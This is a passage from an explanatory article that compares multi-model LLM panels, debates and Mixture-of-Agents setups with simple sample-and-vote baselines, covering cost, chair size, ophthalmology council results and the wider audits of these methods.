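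The study recommends sample-and-vote for budgets up to about three times the cost of one answer, and Mixture-of-Agents above that. Spending about five times the cost of one answer brings most of the gain. However, the study tested only models that don't reason at length before answering, and extended reasoning is another way to spend the same budget.

It also helps a designer decide where to save money. A small chair with large members scored 69.6 per cent, while a large chair with small members scored 52.9. In Wang and colleagues' Mixture-of-Agents, by contrast, changing the chair changed the score by almost 20 points. The large members in the newer test had already merged one another's answers in the middle layers, which probably left the final chair with less to do. But the chair wrote only one of the 16 texts, so making it smaller saved little money. Using small members was a poor way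 to save, because no set-up made entirely of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 53 per cent, while a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3.

### How strong are the favourable cases?

The ophthalmology councils adapted from Karpathy's code provide the best evidence for using a chair. The table compares each council with its own members on 100 written patient cases.

| Council | Correct, members (%) | Correct, council (%) | Harmful, members (%) | Harmful, council (%) |
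|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading proprietary models | 90.8 | 95.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| Fast proprietary models | 86.5 | 96.0 | 31.8 | 16.0 |
| Open models | 83.2 | 91.0 | 38.5 | 22.0 |

The fall in harmful answers is large, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 17 points for the leading models. But the baseline is effectively the average of the four members' separate results, so the council could still have done worse than its best member. This would be the case if the leading models had scored 96, 92, 89 and 86 per cent, which also averages 90.8. Spending wasn't matched either, because the council used nine calls and the baseline used one.

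A better control than a vote would have the council's best member write four answers, review them and synthesise them itself. A vote wouldn't suit answers that include management plans as well as diagnoses. If the single model matched the council, the benefit would come from drafting and reviewing, which doesn't require four different models. It would also be worth comparing a panel of cheap models with one expensive model. The panel might compete, since the fast models' council produced fewer harmful answers than the leading models did on average. Whether it would save money depends on the models' prices.

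On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a new model overtook a panel within nine days. A system by Johan Land, which ran models from three developers in parallel, led with 72.9 per cent on 3 February 2026. By 12 February Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for extended reasoning, had reached 84.6 per cent. One case can't establish how long a panel's lead typically lasts, and the two scores don't compare the systems at equal cost. A panel's builder can add the new model, but the panel then has to beat that model working alone. Anyone planning to use a panel for a year should therefore account for the work of repeating this test after each major release.

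### Which tasks favour a panel?

The comparisons differ most in what they use as a baseline.

| Study | Design | Baseline | Result | Cost matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | Several debate formats, GPT-3.5 | Sample-and-vote, Medprompt | No reliable lead for debate | No, but recorded |
| Choi and colleagues | Five copies of a small model | Vote on their first answers | Vote ahead, 76.9 to 73.8 with Qwen | No, the vote cost less |
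| *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* | Three-member teams, logic puzzles | Same team before debate | Rise from 6.0 to 46.7 with six characters | No |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | Three members, three rounds | Vote over nine answers | No lead for debate | By number of answers |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Five members, three rounds | Sample-and-vote | 56.7 for debate, 58.1 for the vote | By tokens, and the vote used fewer |
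| Wunderlich and colleagues | Debate and Mixture-of-Agents | Sample-and-vote | 70.0 and 71.4, against 68.7 | Roughly, by a shared limit |
| Ophthalmology councils | Four models and a chair | Average member, one answer | Harmful answers cut from 22.5 to 10.0 for leading models | No |

Sample-and-vote is the sensible default for answers that can be checked, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's wider audit supports this. In 474 comparisons with sample-and-vote or a baseline with matched resources, panels did no better 74 per cent of the time and scored 4.2 points lower on average. Where the studies had matched some resource, the average deficit was only 1.2 points. The audit includes the results of Smit, Choi, Wunderlich and their colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence. Six of its nine studies were sceptical audits, so it can't show how often panels help in general.

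Running a debate only on difficult questions could lower its cost. *iMAD* proposes this because a single model's first answer is often right, but it also notes that models can be highly confident in wrong answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) uses a program to decide from three separate answers whether to start a debate. On average, debate beat voting only slightly, with many gains and losses cancelling out. The program could find questions where a debate would be safe, but not those where it would help. If a calculation or a test can settle a question, running it is usually a better use of the money than a debate, and a single model can use the result as well as a panel can.

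A chair most plausibly has an advantage on open-ended reports, because it can include a point that only one member made. The ophthalmology result and the gains in breadth from Microsoft's Critique fit this, though neither test matched spending. In a small summarising test by Choi and colleagues, discussion made little difference. The best member's word overlap with a reference summary was 27.6 per cent without discussion and 28.3 per cent after three rounds, and a second measure fell slightly. Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a report is complete or correct. The most useful baseline for a mixed panel is one strong model that writes several drafts and merges them, since this method, called Self-MoA, often did better than a mixture of models.

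A panel cannot improve accuracy on judgements that have no agreed answer. Members also rarely change their answers, as the survey debates in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* showed, so most of the variety is present before the discussion starts. To see the range of opinion, a user can ask four models once each and use a fifth call to map the differences. That takes five calls instead of nine and skips the stage in which every model reads every answer.
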